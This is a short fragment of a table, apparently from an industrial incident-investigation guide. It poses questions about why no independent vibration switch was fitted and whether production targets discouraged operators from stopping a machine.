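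| **Fallback:** Why was there no independent vibration switch? Look for a proposal that somebody rejected, and the reason. | **Intentions:** Did a production or savings target discourage stopping a machine? Read the targets and ask other operators how managers applied them. |
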